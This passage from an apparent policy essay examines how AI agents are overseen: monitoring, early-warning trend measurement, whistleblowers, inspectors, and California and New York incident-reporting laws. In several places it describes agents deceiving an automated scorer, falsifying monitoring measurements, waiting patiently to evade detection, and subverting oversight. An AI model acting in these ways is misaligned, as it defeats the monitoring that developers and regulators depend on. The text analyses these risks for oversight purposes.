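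Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously once deployed, and keep adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded the testing and monitoring. They also recommend written criteria for disqualifying a model and procedures for revoking its access.

The argument for continuous checks is even stronger for models than for people, because a supplier may have replaced the model last week, while an employee who passed a background check last year is still the same person. The analogy is weaker on what the checks should look for, since nobody has a tested list of warning signs for a model. Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". That goes too far, because much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, and they acknowledge that models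 may behave differently in actual use.

They say little about the workload of reviewing alerts. If each GenAI.mil user started one agent run a day, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,300 false alerts daily, and on classified networks every reviewer would need a security clearance. Revoking access could also be difficult. Officials will want very strong evidence before suspending a model, because doing so removes every copy at once, whereas suspending a suspected employee removes only one person.

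### Watching for trends

Some proposals are meant to give warning before any single incident is serious. A developer could estimate what share of its agents' work is unauthorised, set an unacceptable level, and decide in advance what to do when the share approaches it.

The warning has to come early enough to allow for delays. Suppose unauthorised activity doubles every month, measuring it takes two months, and responding takes one more. By the time the response takes effect, activity will be eight times what the latest measurement shows. The company therefore has to act when the measured share reaches an eighth of the unacceptable level. If it measured in two weeks and responded in two more, it could wait until the share reached half.

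As with cartels, a rising count may only reflect better detection. Running the current monitor on both old and new logs removes most of this ambiguity because it applies the same test to both periods. It also shows how much the earlier monitor missed. OpenAI is now reviewing its logs of agent activity back to January 2026. The review could provide such a comparison if OpenAI publishes the results by month.

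A monitor that catches only a tenth of all misbehaviour can still show a trend accurately, as long as the cases it catches are typical. Patient agents would be the exception, because an agent that behaves well for months while waiting for one valuable opportunity adds almost nothing to the count. Early-warning schemes also need people or models to make the measurements, and misaligned agents that did much of that work could falsify the results. These schemes are therefore most reliable while most agents are trustworthy, and they can't certify that most of a company's agents still are.

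### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Employees can warn outsiders when a company ignores its own alarms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which is about enforcing an international halt to some AI research, proposes secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers and rewards modelled on the SEC's. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar rewards probably encouraged employees to report health-care fraud. But managers who dismiss a worrying alert about an AI system may have broken no law, so there may be no penalty to share with the engineer who reports them.

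California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. It requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on the risks of serious incidents, and to give whoever files a report monthly updates on its status, which at least makes a warning harder to forget. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law's safety requirements are binding, so whistleblower protections also apply when a company violates them.

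Another option is to station outside inspectors at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests something similar for high-risk AI organisations. A resident inspector could have asked in June why the test was continuing. Companies would object that inspectors might leak their secrets, and inspectors who work in one place for years can come to see things as the company does.

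The same paper considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices, which is a much greater intrusion. It argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is true of the AI systems themselves, but their logs also contain what employees and customers asked them to do. Keeping these logs for years makes slow operations easier to detect, but it also means that a theft of the logs would expose more people's private information. One partial solution is to have an AI model read the logs and show people only the passages relevant to a suspicion. Somebody would then have to check that the model isn't leaving out relevant passages.

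### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California and New York both require developers to report critical safety incidents. Under California's SB 53, a company has 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make detailed rules. Developers must disclose whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and members of the public can also submit reports, according to the risk publisher IRMI.

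These deadlines apply only to serious cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July operation injured nobody, and its agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, so the deadlines may not have applied to it.

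A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up detection. The Australian government says that OpenAI told it about a breach of the national health-care system 84 days after it happened. If OpenAI took 80 of those days to find the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by one day. It might not have shortened the delay at all, because companies report to the state, not to the victim.

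Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the New York legislators' version of the bill required companies to report threats they believed to be imminent as well as incidents that had definitely occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal, like California's law, covered only the incidents. Reports of suspected threats could give the state time to act, but they would also include many false alarms. A small office that received hundreds of them might mishandle them, as the SEC mishandled the complaints about Madoff.

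New York might receive fewer reports than its law appears to require, because the text published by the New York State Senate lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard, which doesn't have to require reports to the state.

The public will see little of what companies report. CalMatters (2025) explains that Californians can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets. California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and it keeps these confidential too. Some secrecy is sensible, because other agents could learn from a detailed report what a monitor misses. But it also prevents outside researchers from estimating how often incidents occur or how long they stay hidden. Starting in 2027,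 the state will publish summaries of the incident reports.

OpenAI has started to publish some cases voluntarily. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Researchers can learn from the details, but they can't use the number of reports to estimate how common such behaviour is, because the company decides which cases to investigate and publish.
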